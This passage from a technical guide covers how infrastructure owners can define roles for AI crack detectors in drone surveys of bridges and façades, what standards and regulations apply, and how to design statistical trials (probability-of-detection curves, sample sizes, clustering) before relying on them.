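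One advantage of a shared fault is that, once somebody discovers it, the supplier can retrain the detector and rerun it on the stored photographs of every bridge.

The other objection is that reviewers may stop looking where the detector has marked nothing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI programs that check software for security flaws, summarises the research on how people use automated aids. People sometimes make errors of commission, by following wrong advice, and errors of omission, by missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Errors of omission are the greater danger in a photographic survey, because the Ghent reviewers could reject a false mark in a few seconds, but somebody has to search all of an unmarked wall to confirm that it is sound.

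In the closest experiment on images, *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. They were more accurate with AI assistance overall, but their accuracy fell significantly when the AI described or classified a defect wrongly. Detailed background knowledge about the task reduced some of the harm. The size of the effect may differ for bridge inspectors, but there is little reason to think they are immune to it.

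The Japanese framework is meant to shift inspectors' attention from exhaustive search to checking the marked places, but they are still expected to examine the whole deck up close. An inspector who is short of time may check only the marked places.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, people are less likely to follow an aid's mistakes if they must decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. On a bridge, the inspector would search first and look at the detector's marks afterwards. This helps protect against missing defects that the detector fails to mark, but the inspector must still do the full search, so the detector saves little or no time.

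False calls can cause the opposite problem, because people often stop using an aid that makes too many of them. The Ghent reviewers rejected about 26 candidates for every one they kept. After hours of this, a reviewer may well reject a real defect out of habit.

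## Deciding what the detector may be relied on for

The Ghent reviewers looked only at places the detector had marked, while under the Japanese proposal, inspectors would examine the whole deck and treat the marks as an extra. The same detector could do either job, but a crack it missed would matter far more in Ghent. An owner therefore has to decide what the detector is for before judging whether its recall is good enough.

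The nuclear industry has the clearest guidance on deciding what a detector may be relied on for. ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, advises power-plant operators on how to prove that an inspection method works. Its *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) covers software that analyses data from any inspection method, and its principles also suit inspections outside nuclear plants.

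### Four roles for the software

ENIQ distinguishes four roles:

- **Second check:** a person analyses all the data, and the software then analyses it independently.
- **Aid:** a person still goes through all the data, but the software draws attention to suspicious areas.
- **Filter:** the software picks out suspicious areas, and people look only at those.
- **Fully automatic analysis:** the software finds, locates, classifies and measures defects without a person.

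When the detector is used as a filter, responsibility for missed defects passes to the software. With an aid, a person looks at every photograph and may catch defects the software missed, and ENIQ holds the human analyst responsible. Nobody sees the photographs a filter leaves unmarked, so the lack of a mark is the only evidence that the wall in them is sound. Testing a filter therefore has to concentrate on whether it finds defects and locates them correctly.

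ENIQ calls this proof "qualification". It combines a written case, which gathers all the evidence that the method works, with trials on test pieces that contain known defects.

ENIQ finds that software needs qualification in every role, though what the qualification has to prove differs. This includes software used as a second check after a person has done the full analysis, because people who know that software will check their work may let its results influence them. The second check then becomes an aid, which needs qualification because its marks affect where people look and what they conclude.

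Software that prepares data for people can also filter out real defects before anyone sees them. In a drone survey, a program might delete blurred photographs or, as in Ghent, discard boxes that miss the 3D model. An owner should ask about these steps as well as about the detector.

### The four roles on one tower

Suppose a drone takes 4,000 photographs of a concrete tower above a busy pavement, and 20 of them each show a different piece of concrete close to falling. A person who searches every photograph finds 16 of the 20 pieces. The detector marks 400 photographs, including 14 of the 20, and its misses are unrelated to the person's. These figures are invented, and 70% recall is generous for a façade absent from the detector's training data.

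| Role | Photographs people search | Dangerous pieces found | What a miss by the detector costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | 4,000 | About 19 | Nothing, compared with having no software, if the person's search was independent |
| Aid | 4,000 | About 19 at best | A defect, if the missing mark makes the reviewer less careful |
| Filter | 400 | 14 | The piece stays on the wall until it falls or somebody inspects again |
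| Fully automatic | 0 | 14 | The same as for a filter, and nobody corrects wrong labels or false calls |

The result with the aid depends on how many of the six unmarked pieces the reviewer finds. A reviewer who searches as carefully as before will find about five. One who finds fewer than two will end up with fewer than 16 in total, which is worse than working without the software. A reviewer who relies too much on the marks may even skip the unmarked photographs, and the aid then works as a filter although nobody decided to use it as one.

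At 30 seconds a photograph, the full search takes about 33 hours and the filtered one a little over three. On this tower, the filter would save the owner about 30 hours of desk work, but the search would find two fewer dangerous pieces than a person working alone. That is a poor trade-off above a pavement, but it might be a good one for an owner who only wants to know which walls need cleaning, because a missed stain does little harm.

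An owner can therefore use one detector differently for each defect. For example, it could be a filter for rust stains and an aid for cracks. It does not help with hollow tiles that look sound.

### Who answers for a photograph nobody opened

Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships and checks ships against them, has published a guidance note on AI in non-destructive examination (testing that does not damage the object). The note leaves responsibility for inspection results with qualified people and organisations. *Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper on decisions in AI-supported testing, also places ultimate responsibility with the human.

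This seems to contradict ENIQ only because "responsibility" has two meanings here. ENIQ is describing who does the work of finding defects, and so whose performance needs proof, while Lloyd's Register is describing who is accountable for the result. An inspector who signs off a filtered survey is accountable for thousands of photographs that nobody has looked at, and only evidence of the detector's recall can justify the signature.

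### The surveyors' standard

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026 and binds RICS members and the firms it regulates. It applies when AI output has a material impact on a surveying service. One of its examples is output that recommends which part of a building to investigate for a fault, as a façade detector does when used as an aid or a filter.

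Before using such a system, a firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task. It must also ask the supplier in writing about the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, any known gaps, and the supplier's liability. If the supplier does not answer, the firm can still go ahead, but it must record the missing information as a risk.

The requirement on testing is weaker. A firm must record how far the system has been tested for its purpose, but the standard sets no minimum, so a firm could apparently comply by recording that nobody had tested the detector.

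A qualified, named surveyor must accept responsibility for using the detector's output and document the assumptions, the concerns about reliability and whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose. If it cannot, the firm must tell the client in writing.

When software produces large numbers of outputs, Pullinger and Rowlands do not expect a written decision on each one, but firms must check random samples at regular intervals. The standard does not give a sample size or require the sample to include photographs without marks. A firm that checks only the marks will find false calls but not missed defects.

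Even a sample of unmarked photographs needs to be large. On the example tower, 3,600 photographs have no mark, and six of them show a dangerous piece. A random sample of 100 has only about a 16% chance of including any of the six. Raising that chance to 50% requires nearly 400 photographs, and the person checking them still has to spot the defect.

The standard binds only RICS members and RICS-regulated firms, not other owners or engineering firms. But if an owner hires a regulated firm, the firm must explain in writing, before using the software, when and why it will use it. The contract must say whether the client can opt out and how to seek redress. On request, the firm must also describe its checks on the supplier and its decisions about reliability.

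### Guidance from classification societies and ENIQ

The guidance note from Lloyd's Register is advisory and does not replace any mandatory rule or qualification requirement. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025), from Bureau Veritas, another classification society, also consists of recommendations. They are for ships and offshore structures, but much of the advice would suit a façade survey.

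NI692 grades automation from A0, where the software takes no action, to A4, where it works alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. Bureau Veritas gives a grade of A2 to software that draws boxes around corrosion, which means that an operator must approve its decisions. The operator can accept or reject each box but has nothing to approve where the software draws none, so for unmarked steel the software is arguably working at a higher grade. An owner who uses such a scale should grade the marked and unmarked areas separately.

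NI692 also includes a sample evaluation report with minimum scores that a supplier might quote as limits: 0.90 for accuracy, 0.75 for mean IoU and 0.80 for accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Bureau Veritas uses them to show how a developer might document its own criteria. The accuracy figures would also make poor limits for a crack detector, because software that marks nothing can exceed them where cracks are rare.

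The more useful advice is to write down the conditions in which the system may operate and what happens outside them. For a façade, these conditions could include the wall materials, camera distance and light. A person would fully search any photographs that fall outside them, so the detector would act as a filter only where somebody had shown that it works. Bureau Veritas may also require a new risk assessment when a system moves to a new environment or its performance drops significantly. It recommends monitoring how far operators rely on the system, which could reveal that they have begun to use an aid as a filter.

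ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) is also voluntary unless a regulator or a contract adopts it. It is not meant as a code or standard, and it leaves the parties to decide whether an inspection needs qualification. It advises considering qualification where poor results could have serious safety or economic consequences, or where the technique is new. Both conditions apply to a crack detector used on a tower above a pavement.

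Full nuclear-style qualification would be expensive, and ENIQ (2025) explains how to scale it down for parts of a power plant outside the reactor systems and for other industries. The effort depends on the risk if the component fails, how much its safety depends on the inspection, and any legal requirements. For a low-risk component, the owner's staff can form a temporary panel to judge the evidence, provided they are independent of the people who run and maintain the plant. A Czech research centre has used ENIQ's approach to qualify six inspection methods for fossil-fuel power stations.

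The 2025 paper does not discuss machine learning, so an owner would have to combine it with the 2021 guidance on roles. A filter on the example tower would need strong evidence, because a loose piece that the detector misses may not be found before it falls. It would need less evidence if a rope team were going to tap the whole façade a few months later.

The most recent practical example is an inspection procedure in which an AI tool assists with detection. A speaker from SQC, a Swedish qualification body, presented the procedure's qualification in London in May 2025 at the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) *Workshop on requirements for regulatory, insurance and legal acceptance of automated decision-making*, according to the workshop programme.

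### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but most of its requirements for safety software apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains that a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws, if the product needs an outside assessment. Software that analyses photographs of a building will not normally be classed as high-risk in this way.

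The second is a list of uses. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the infrastructure uses listed are safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Buildings are not on the list, so a façade detector is probably not high-risk.

Bridges are less clear, since they carry road traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. It excludes software used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience or quality control. A filter that misses a serious crack in a bridge could well endanger people. But a program that analyses inspection photographs does not manage or operate traffic, so it may fall outside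 the list anyway.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with classification but are not legally binding. A road authority should ask the supplier to state in writing how it classifies the detector, and why.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the product route. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a change. A bridge detector that a road authority buys today could therefore come under the rules in 2030 if it counts as high-risk.

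Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the people who operate it for them, whatever the system's risk class. They need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Façade inspection rules

City façade rules can limit what a detector may be relied on for, because they may require a person to reach the wall. New York's rule, as amended in 2020, covers buildings taller than six storeys and requires an inspection every five years, including close-up examination at intervals of no more than 60 feet (18 m) along façades that face a public right of way. Using drones or high-resolution photography does not remove the requirement for close-up examination.

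Singapore's façade inspection scheme, which began in 2022, requires an inspection every seven years for most buildings more than 20 years old and taller than 13 m. Inspectors must examine the whole façade visually and at least 10% of each side at close range. Drone photographs can help with the visual examination but do not replace the close-range one.

Once a building is 30 years old, Hong Kong can require a registered inspector to inspect it every ten years. It is less clear how far drone photographs can replace close inspection there, so an owner should settle this with the inspector and the Buildings Department before paying for a flight. The rules in all three cities may have changed, so the owner should check the current text.

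If nobody looks at the wall between inspections, a loose piece that the filter misses could stay up for five years in New York, seven in Singapore and ten in Hong Kong.

### Binding rules and numerical limits

| Document | Who must follow it | Numerical limits on a detector's performance |
|---|---|---|
| RICS standard (Pullinger and Rowlands) | RICS members and regulated firms | None |
| Lloyd's Register guidance note | Nobody, as it is advisory | Any figure would only be a recommendation |
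| Bureau Veritas NI692 | Nobody, as it consists of recommendations | Only in worked examples |
| ENIQ guidance on machine learning, 2021 | Nobody, unless a regulator or contract adopts it | None, as those who judge the qualification set the criteria |
| ENIQ paper on non-nuclear use, 2025 | Nobody, unless a regulator or contract adopts it | None |
| EU AI Act | Organisations that supply or use AI in the EU, with most duties limited to high-risk systems | None |
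| New York and Singapore façade rules | Owners of the buildings they cover | None, but they set minimum amounts of close inspection |

No binding rule here sets a recall figure that an owner can demand, so the contract has to specify one. It also has to state the detector's role, the types and sizes of defect it must find, and who will look at the photographs in which it marks nothing.

The use of automated analysis in testing also depends on the support of insurers and regulators and on how case law develops (BINDT, 2026). An owner who wants to use a detector as a filter should get the insurer's written agreement before anyone stops searching the unmarked photographs.

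## Running a trial before relying on a detector

A trial compares the detector's marks with a careful hand survey of structures that were not used to develop the detector. It is usually the only direct evidence an owner can get of how well the detector works on their own structures.

The steps below use the example of a fictional road authority with 60 reinforced-concrete bridges. It plans to photograph each bridge by drone and have inspectors look only at the places where a detector marks a crack. Most of the methods come from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to prove which defects an inspection can find.

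### State what the detector must find, and where

ENIQ advises plant operators to write down the types, sizes and positions of the defects, and the performance they need, before any testing starts. The authority wants to detect at least 90% of cracks that are 0.3 mm wide at their widest point on the undersides and abutments of its bridges. It chose 0.3 mm because Wisconsin DOT's mildest condition state for reinforced concrete ends at that width. An owner of prestressed beams would need a smaller crack width and a separate trial.

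The specification also lists the conditions:

- the drone and camera, with each pixel covering no more than 0.1 mm of concrete
- a camera angle within 30 degrees of square-on
- daylight or flash, and no rain in the previous 24 hours
- bare concrete, with or without stains and white deposits

Photographs that don't meet these conditions go straight to a person. Damp and delamination need separate targets, since a detector that finds cracks may be useless for both.

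The authority also has to decide what counts as finding a crack. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, accepted a predicted box if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was at least 0.2, or if either box covered at least 80% of the other. The usual IoU limit of 0.5 would have rejected many boxes that would have guided an inspector to a crack. For a filter, the authority can use an even simpler rule and count a crack as found if at least one photograph has a mark within 10 cm of it, because an inspector who goes to that spot will see it.

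### Freeze the software

ENIQ recommends testing only software that has stopped learning, so that its performance can't change during the trial or afterwards. The supplier should provide a numbered version and record everything that affects its output, including the threshold, the size at which the software analyses images, and any step that discards photographs or marks.

The supplier may want to tune the detector to local concrete first. The authority can set aside three bridges for that, but must then leave them out of the trial, just as test images are kept separate from training images. The threshold also needs to be final before the trial starts. Kompanets and colleagues picked theirs after plotting missed cracks against false detections, apparently on the same images they then used to measure the detector's performance. At that threshold, the detector missed 10% of the cracks and made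 false detections in 20% of the images. Because the threshold was chosen to suit those images, the error rates on new ones will probably be somewhat higher.

The supplier can still improve the software after it has been frozen. ENIQ describes an arrangement in which a second copy learns from new inspections while the frozen copy is used to carry them out. The second copy's results aren't used in inspections until it has passed its own trial.

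### Choose the bridges and photograph them first

The authority draws ten of the remaining 57 bridges at random, because a supplier, or an engineer who wants easy access, might choose clean ones. A random draw can still miss an uncommon surface, so the authority checks that the ten include damp and heavily stained concrete. ENIQ suggests treating defect types that were scarce in the training data as worst cases, which is a good reason to ask the supplier what the training photographs showed.

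The trial must include plenty of sound concrete as well as cracks. ENIQ asks for enough of both to limit the influence of chance.

The drone should fly before inspectors mark the concrete, because a detector may respond to the markings instead of the cracks. The Kompanets test may have had this problem. Its 239 test images were the ones in which inspectors' markings showed the crack's length, since the team had no other record of it. Every image also showed a crack that an inspector had already found and photographed on purpose. Both facts probably made the images easier for a detector than those from an ordinary drone survey.

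The supplier receives the photographs but not the bridges' inspection records. ENIQ recommends supervising a blind trial throughout and locking away all documents about the defects. A bridge owner can't hide the bridge, but can keep the trial photographs from the supplier by running the frozen software on its own computer.

### Survey the same bridges by hand

The reference survey follows within a few days, because cracks open and close with temperature and damp patches dry out. Inspectors work from a lift at arm's length, without seeing the detector's marks. They measure each crack at its widest point with a crack gauge, a clear card printed with lines of known width, and note whether the surface is clean, stained or damp. They tap the concrete to find hollow areas and take moisture-meter readings inside and outside each stain. Some meters measure electrical resistance, which both moisture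 and salts lower, so a high reading on a white deposit needs checking with a second method.

The position of each crack matters as much as its width. The teams in the FHWA's deck survey probably drew some delaminations in the wrong place because they could not mark the deck. In this trial, the drone has already flown, so an inspector can photograph each crack beside a numbered sticker and then remove the sticker.

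Even a survey like this misses cracks. The authority can estimate how many by sending two inspectors separately. Suppose that on one bridge the first finds 40 cracks and the second finds 35, of which 28 are the same. The second inspector found 28 of the first one's 40 cracks, or 70%. If 70% is also the second inspector's recall for the whole bridge, then 35 is 70% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, the estimate is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the number in common:

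40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50

Together the inspectors found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different cracks, so they probably missed about three.

The estimate assumes that the second inspector is equally likely to find a crack whether or not the first one did. In practice, both will find the wide cracks and tend to miss the faint ones. If the bridge had 20 more hairline cracks that neither could see, the calculation would still give 50. The result is closer to a minimum, so it is better to calculate it separately for cracks above and below 0.3 mm. The estimate also depends on matching the two lists correctly. If the inspectors had failed to recognise four of their shared cracks as the same, they would have counted 24 in common and estimated 58.

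The detector will also mark some places where neither inspector recorded a crack. Someone should go back and check them, because a few will be real cracks. These real cracks should not count as false calls, but it is safer to leave them out of the recall calculation too. Nobody has searched for cracks that both the inspectors and the detector missed, so adding only the ones the detector found would overstate its recall.

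### How many cracks the trial needs

The aviation standard is to show at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, often written 90/95. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) explain in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* that NASA requires this of methods and inspectors that check fracture-critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft. One accepted way to show this is to test 29 specimens with flaws of the target size and find every one.

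The trial uses 29 specimens because a detector that finds exactly 90% of such flaws has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding all 29, and a worse detector has a smaller chance. If the detector finds them all, the owner can therefore be just over 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of such flaws. With 28 specimens, a 90% detector's chance of finding them all would be 5.2%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

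The trial needs 46 cracks to reach the same standard if the detector misses one, and 61 if it misses two. The table also gives the chance that better detectors would pass.

| Cracks tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if it really finds 90% | If it finds 95% | If it finds 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

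The smallest trial is cheap, but a detector that finds 95% of the cracks would fail it about three times in four. An owner who wants a good detector to pass would need to pay for a trial with more cracks.

The owner must choose the row before the trial. If the owner tests 29 cracks, sees one miss and then adds 17 more in the hope of reaching 46 with no further miss, a detector that finds only 90% of cracks gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance to about 7%. Retesting with a fresh set of cracks after each failure is worse, because five attempts at 29 cracks would give the same detector about a 21% chance of passing at least once.

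The 90% figure is a convention from aerospace, and a bridge owner may reasonably choose a lower one if other inspections will follow. Finding 14 out of 14 cracks shows a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, and finding nine out of nine shows at least 70%. NIST (2020), the US standards institute, has published methods for calculating such confidence bounds for both detection rates and false-alarm rates.

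Koshti and colleagues also describe a method that can work with as few as ten flaws, but it won't help here because it uses the strength of each signal instead of a find or miss, and assumes that the strengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Kompanets and colleagues looked at the confidence scores of their crack detector and found that the errors were not normally distributed, so they converted the scores into finds and misses.

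### Cracks on the same bridge

All these figures assume that each crack is an independent test. But cracks on one bridge share the same concrete, dirt and light, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss its neighbours. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results on the same bridge are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

Suppose the hand survey finds 300 cracks on the ten bridges, about 30 on each. With n cracks in all, m on each bridge and a correlation ρ, the trial is worth roughly

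n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cracks. If ρ is 0.2, the trial is worth 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 300 ÷ 6.8, or about 44 cracks. The loss in precision is large. If the detector found 80% of the 300 cracks, a calculation that ignored the clustering would put its true recall between about 75% and 85%. With 44 cracks the range is about 68% to 92%.

Adding more cracks from the same bridges to the trial barely helps. However many cracks each bridge has, ten bridges with ρ = 0.2 cannot give more information than 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 independent cracks. The 29-crack test has the same weakness. If all 29 were on one bridge, with the same ρ, they would be equivalent to between four and five independent cracks, and a perfect result would be very weak evidence of how the detector performs on the other 59 bridges.

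Similarly, six overlapping photographs of one crack test the detector on only one crack. Koshti and colleagues also don't accept repeat measurements of the same specimen as a substitute for measuring new specimens.

Nobody knows ρ before the trial, and ten bridges give only a rough estimate of it afterwards. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but assuming zero seems unwise because scores on CODEBRIM fell for one group of three held-out bridges and rose for another.

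### Fit a curve of detection against width

A single recall figure depends on which cracks the bridges have. A probability of detection (POD) curve avoids this by giving the chance of detection at each crack size. Engineers already use POD curves for detectors that learn from data. For example, Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues (2023), in *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data*, used one in the certification step for software that reads ultrasonic scans of aircraft panels.

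The usual curve starts from the odds of detection, which are the chance of finding a crack divided by the chance of missing it. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the width, w:

ln(POD ÷ (1 − POD)) = β₀ + β₁ ln w

Solving for POD gives

POD(w) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ ln w))

The software fits the curve by searching for the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the trial's finds and misses most probable. *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection* (Annis and Gandossi, 2012) explains that −β₀ ÷ β₁ is the logarithm of the width at which the detector finds half the cracks, and that 1 ÷ β₁ measures how gradually the curve climbs from near 0 to near 1. Some data fit better with width itself than with its logarithm, so it is worth trying both.

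Suppose the authority's trial gives β₀ = 6.01 and β₁ = 3.17, with w in millimetres. The detector then finds 22% of cracks 0.1 mm wide, 50% at 0.15 mm, 71% at 0.2 mm, 90% at 0.3 mm and 98% at 0.5 mm. Judged by this curve alone, the detector appears to just meet the target.

The curve is an estimate, so the authority needs the width at which detection is at least 90% with 95% confidence, known as a90/95. Kompanets and colleagues describe one way to find it. The software finds every pair of β₀ and β₁ that is reasonably compatible with the trial's results, draws the curve for each pair and takes the lowest value at each width. The width at which the resulting curve reaches 90% is a90/95.

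The next table uses a simpler approximation with a one-sided 95% limit. It assumes that the 300 crack widths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 0.8 mm, and that ρ is 0.2.

| Trial | Equivalent independent cracks | Width found 90% of the time, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cracks, ignoring clustering | 300 | 0.36 mm |
| 30 bridges, 10 cracks each | 107 | 0.42 mm |
| 20 bridges, 15 cracks each | 79 | 0.46 mm |
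| 10 bridges, 30 cracks each | 44 | 0.58 mm |

With ten bridges, the authority can rely on the detector for cracks of about 0.6 mm, twice the width it asked for. If the authority had treated the cracks as independent, it would have reported 0.36 mm. A bigger trial would bring the 0.6 mm figure closer to 0.3 mm but not down to it, because the detector's estimated performance at 0.3 mm is only 90%, and it needs to be clearly better than that to pass.

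Annis and Gandossi recommend at least 60 test defects for a curve based on finds and misses. With fewer, the confidence limits can be too wide to use, the fitting software may fail to produce a result, and the curve can even slope downwards, as if bigger cracks were harder to find. Because the authority's 300 cracks are clustered, they provide less information than 60 independent cracks would.

The sizes of the cracks in the trial also matter, because those the detector will almost certainly find or almost certainly miss add very little information, according to an aircraft engineering handbook on the website of the crack-growth program AFGROW. Dozens of 2 mm cracks would raise the measured recall but leave a90/95 almost unchanged. The most useful cracks in this example are between about 0.1 and 0.4 mm wide. ENIQ also suggests including some defects smaller than the target size, which the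 detector need not find, to see how much margin it has.

*Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, from the US-based standards organisation ASTM, requires that the sizes of the defects are known and documented, that nothing obstructs them, and that the examination is unbiased. A white deposit obstructs the cracks beneath it, so the authority should count those cracks separately instead of including them in the curve.

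### What a real detection curve looks like

Kompanets and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to 239 cracks in steel bridges, using length in millimetres instead of width. On this curve (β₀ = −1.890, β₁ = 0.858), the detector has a 50% chance of finding a crack about 9 mm long and a 90% chance of finding one about 117 mm long. The curve rises very slowly, so the detector finds many short cracks but misses some long ones.

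They compared it with two curves for human inspectors. Campbell and colleagues' curve reaches 90% at about 139 mm, and a curve that DNV GL, a classification society, recommends for offshore structures reaches it at 372 mm. The detector did better than both curves for cracks up to about 150 mm. For longer cracks it did worse than Campbell and colleagues' curve, though they had tested no cracks that long.

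The comparison favours the detector, because the human inspectors had to search for cracks while the detector's photographs already showed them. The comparison is more useful for its method, particularly how it handles image resolution. Adding the number of pixels per millimetre to the formula as a second variable gave a much better fit. By that formula, the chance of finding a 100 mm crack is 47% when each pixel covers 2 mm, 74% at 0.67 mm and 85% at 0.33 mm. An owner who records the pixel size for every crack in a trial can fit the same kind of formula and work out how close the drone needs to fly.

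A curve also lets the owner predict how much the detector will miss on a different mix of cracks. Kompanets and colleagues simulated this with a range of crack lengths. When the average was 118 mm and the spread was equally large, the detector missed 9% of the total crack length, compared with 12% and 22% for the two human curves. When the average was 372 mm, it missed 3.7%, compared with 1.7% and 9.2%.

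### Report false calls, conditions and the worst bridge

A POD result needs an accompanying limit on false calls. Koshti and colleagues' examples limit them to 1% of sound places, with 95% confidence. False calls per square metre are more useful to an owner than a percentage of tiles, which is hard to compare between products that cut their photographs differently.

The authority might report that the ten bridges in its trial have 9,000 square metres of photographed concrete and 106 cracks at least 0.3 mm wide.

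| Surface | Area | Cracks of 0.3 mm or wider | Found | False calls per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and dry | 6,000 m² | 70 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Stained or with white deposits | 2,000 m² | 24 | 22 | 0.75 |
| Damp | 1,000 m² | 12 | 11 | 0.60 |
| All | 9,000 m² | 106 | 103 | 0.30 |

The detector found 103 of the 106 cracks, or 97%. That is higher than the 90% on the curve because most of these cracks are well over 0.3 mm wide. Its recall was 60% over all 300 cracks, including the hairlines. All three figures describe the same detector in the same trial, so a buyer whose supplier offers only one of them should ask which cracks it covers.

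The total also hides differences between surfaces. Clean concrete gave one false call in 10 square metres, while stained concrete gave more than seven. The detector found 11 of 12 cracks in damp concrete, which would be compatible with a true recall of only 66% even if the cracks were independent. If damp bridges matter, the authority needs to include more of them in the trial.

Two of the three missed cracks were on the same bridge, where the detector found six out of eight. The report should name that bridge and give its result, because averages can mislead. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), the US Department of Defense's handbook on probability of detection (POD), gives an example in which pooling data from four engine disks produces an "average" curve that doesn't represent any of them. Confidence limits don't solve this because, as PNNL, a US national laboratory that studied POD for nuclear components,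 notes, they describe the uncertainty in the average POD and not how widely performance varies.

Eight cracks are too few to prove that the detector performs poorly on that bridge, but they are a reason to look at the photographs. If the bridge's concrete has an unusual texture and the same contractor built eight of the other bridges, the detector may perform poorly on those too.

### Set pass marks for the intended role

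The pass marks should be written down before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, people may be tempted to decide afterwards that 0.58 mm is good enough.

Not every detector needs a full trial. For the least critical inspections, ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) accepts a short statement based on existing evidence. That might be enough for a detector used on a footbridge that an inspector also examines by hand every year, but the authority's filter needs much stronger evidence.

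The four roles call for different measurements:

| Role | What the trial measures | A reasonable pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | Real cracks it adds to those a person has already found | Enough extra cracks to justify the time spent on false calls |
| Aid | Cracks that reviewers find with and without the marks | More cracks in total, and no fewer of those the detector leaves unmarked |
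| Filter | POD at the target width, including the person who reviews the marks | 90% with 95% confidence, and no surface or bridge far below the rest |
| Fully automatic | The same as for a filter, plus errors in type, width and position | The filter's marks, and a limit on wrong entries in the records |

If the detector is used as a filter, the trial should include the person who reviews its marks, because people also reject real defects. If the detector marks 90% of the cracks and the reviewer accepts 95% of those marks, together they find only 85.5% of the cracks.

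A detector that assists reviewers needs to be tested with them. The authority could give two groups of reviewers the same photographs and show each group the detector's marks on a different half. Both halves must include cracks that the detector missed. If reviewers find fewer of those cracks with the marks on screen than without them, the marks are making them less careful. Kompanets and colleagues cite one small study in which an inspector found 90% of cracks with a detector's help and 60% without. That overall gain is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many unmarked cracks the inspector overlooked.

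The time available for checking false calls can set the limit on how many are acceptable. The 60 bridges have about 54,000 square metres of concrete, so 0.3 false calls per square metre would mean 16,200 in total. Checking them at eight seconds each, as in the Ghent trial, would take 36 hours. The authority has time for that, but not for ten times as much.

ENIQ gives the example of a much simpler pass mark, which is to find every defect of the target size or larger. The authority's detector would fail, having missed three. It also fails the 90/95 test at 0.3 mm, even if the authority counts all cracks of 0.3 mm or wider together. Clustering makes that result equivalent to roughly one miss in 36 independent cracks, which demonstrates a detection rate of about 87%, short of the required 90%.

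If a detector fails the trial, ENIQ allows the parties to agree on a requirement that the inspection can meet, or to write the limitation on the certificate. The authority could use the detector as a filter for cracks 0.6 mm or wider and send people to look for narrower ones on the bridges where those matter, or it could use the detector's marks as an aid to inspectors. It could also fly closer, or have the supplier retrain the detector, and then run a new trial on other bridges. The detector can't be retrained on the ten trial bridges and then tested on them again.

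### Check the unmarked concrete after adoption

Once the filter is in use, the authority needs a way to find what it misses. The obvious method is to examine randomly chosen unmarked places at arm's length. Suppose the first full survey leaves 200,000 unmarked patches of concrete, each half a metre square, and inspectors check 300 of them and find no cracks.

Finding no cracks in 300 patches rules out a crack rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 1% the chance of drawing 300 patches without a crack would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. That still allows for about 2,000 missed cracks in 200,000 patches. As a rule of thumb, if a check of n patches finds no cracks, the rate could be up to 3 ÷ n. Limiting the possible misses to 200 would take a check of about 3,000 patches with no cracks found.

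The likely number of misses is much lower than that. If the other bridges resemble the trial bridges, the 60 have about 640 cracks of 0.3 mm or wider, and the detector will miss around 18. A random check of 300 patches would have less than a 3% chance of including any of the missed cracks. Such a check can show that a detector has stopped working, but it can't measure the recall of one that works fairly well.

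A better use of the lift is to repeat the full hand survey on two or three whole bridges each year, chosen at random. Each should have about ten cracks of 0.3 mm or wider, and the inspectors can check each one against the detector's marks. The results also add new bridges to the original trial, which improves it more than adding cracks from the same bridges would.

### Watch the false calls

The authority can track the false-call rate without extra work, because reviewers already reject the false marks. ENIQ recommends using this rate as an early warning. Most of the surface is sound, so a detector used on unfamiliar material has far more opportunities for false calls than for misses, and a problem will usually appear first as a rise in false calls. If the trial gave 0.3 false calls per square metre and a new bridge gives 1.2, someone should examine that bridge by hand before assuming its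 unmarked areas are sound.

A sudden drop in false calls deserves the same attention. A bridge with almost none may be very clean, but dark or blurred photographs may also produce few marks of any kind.

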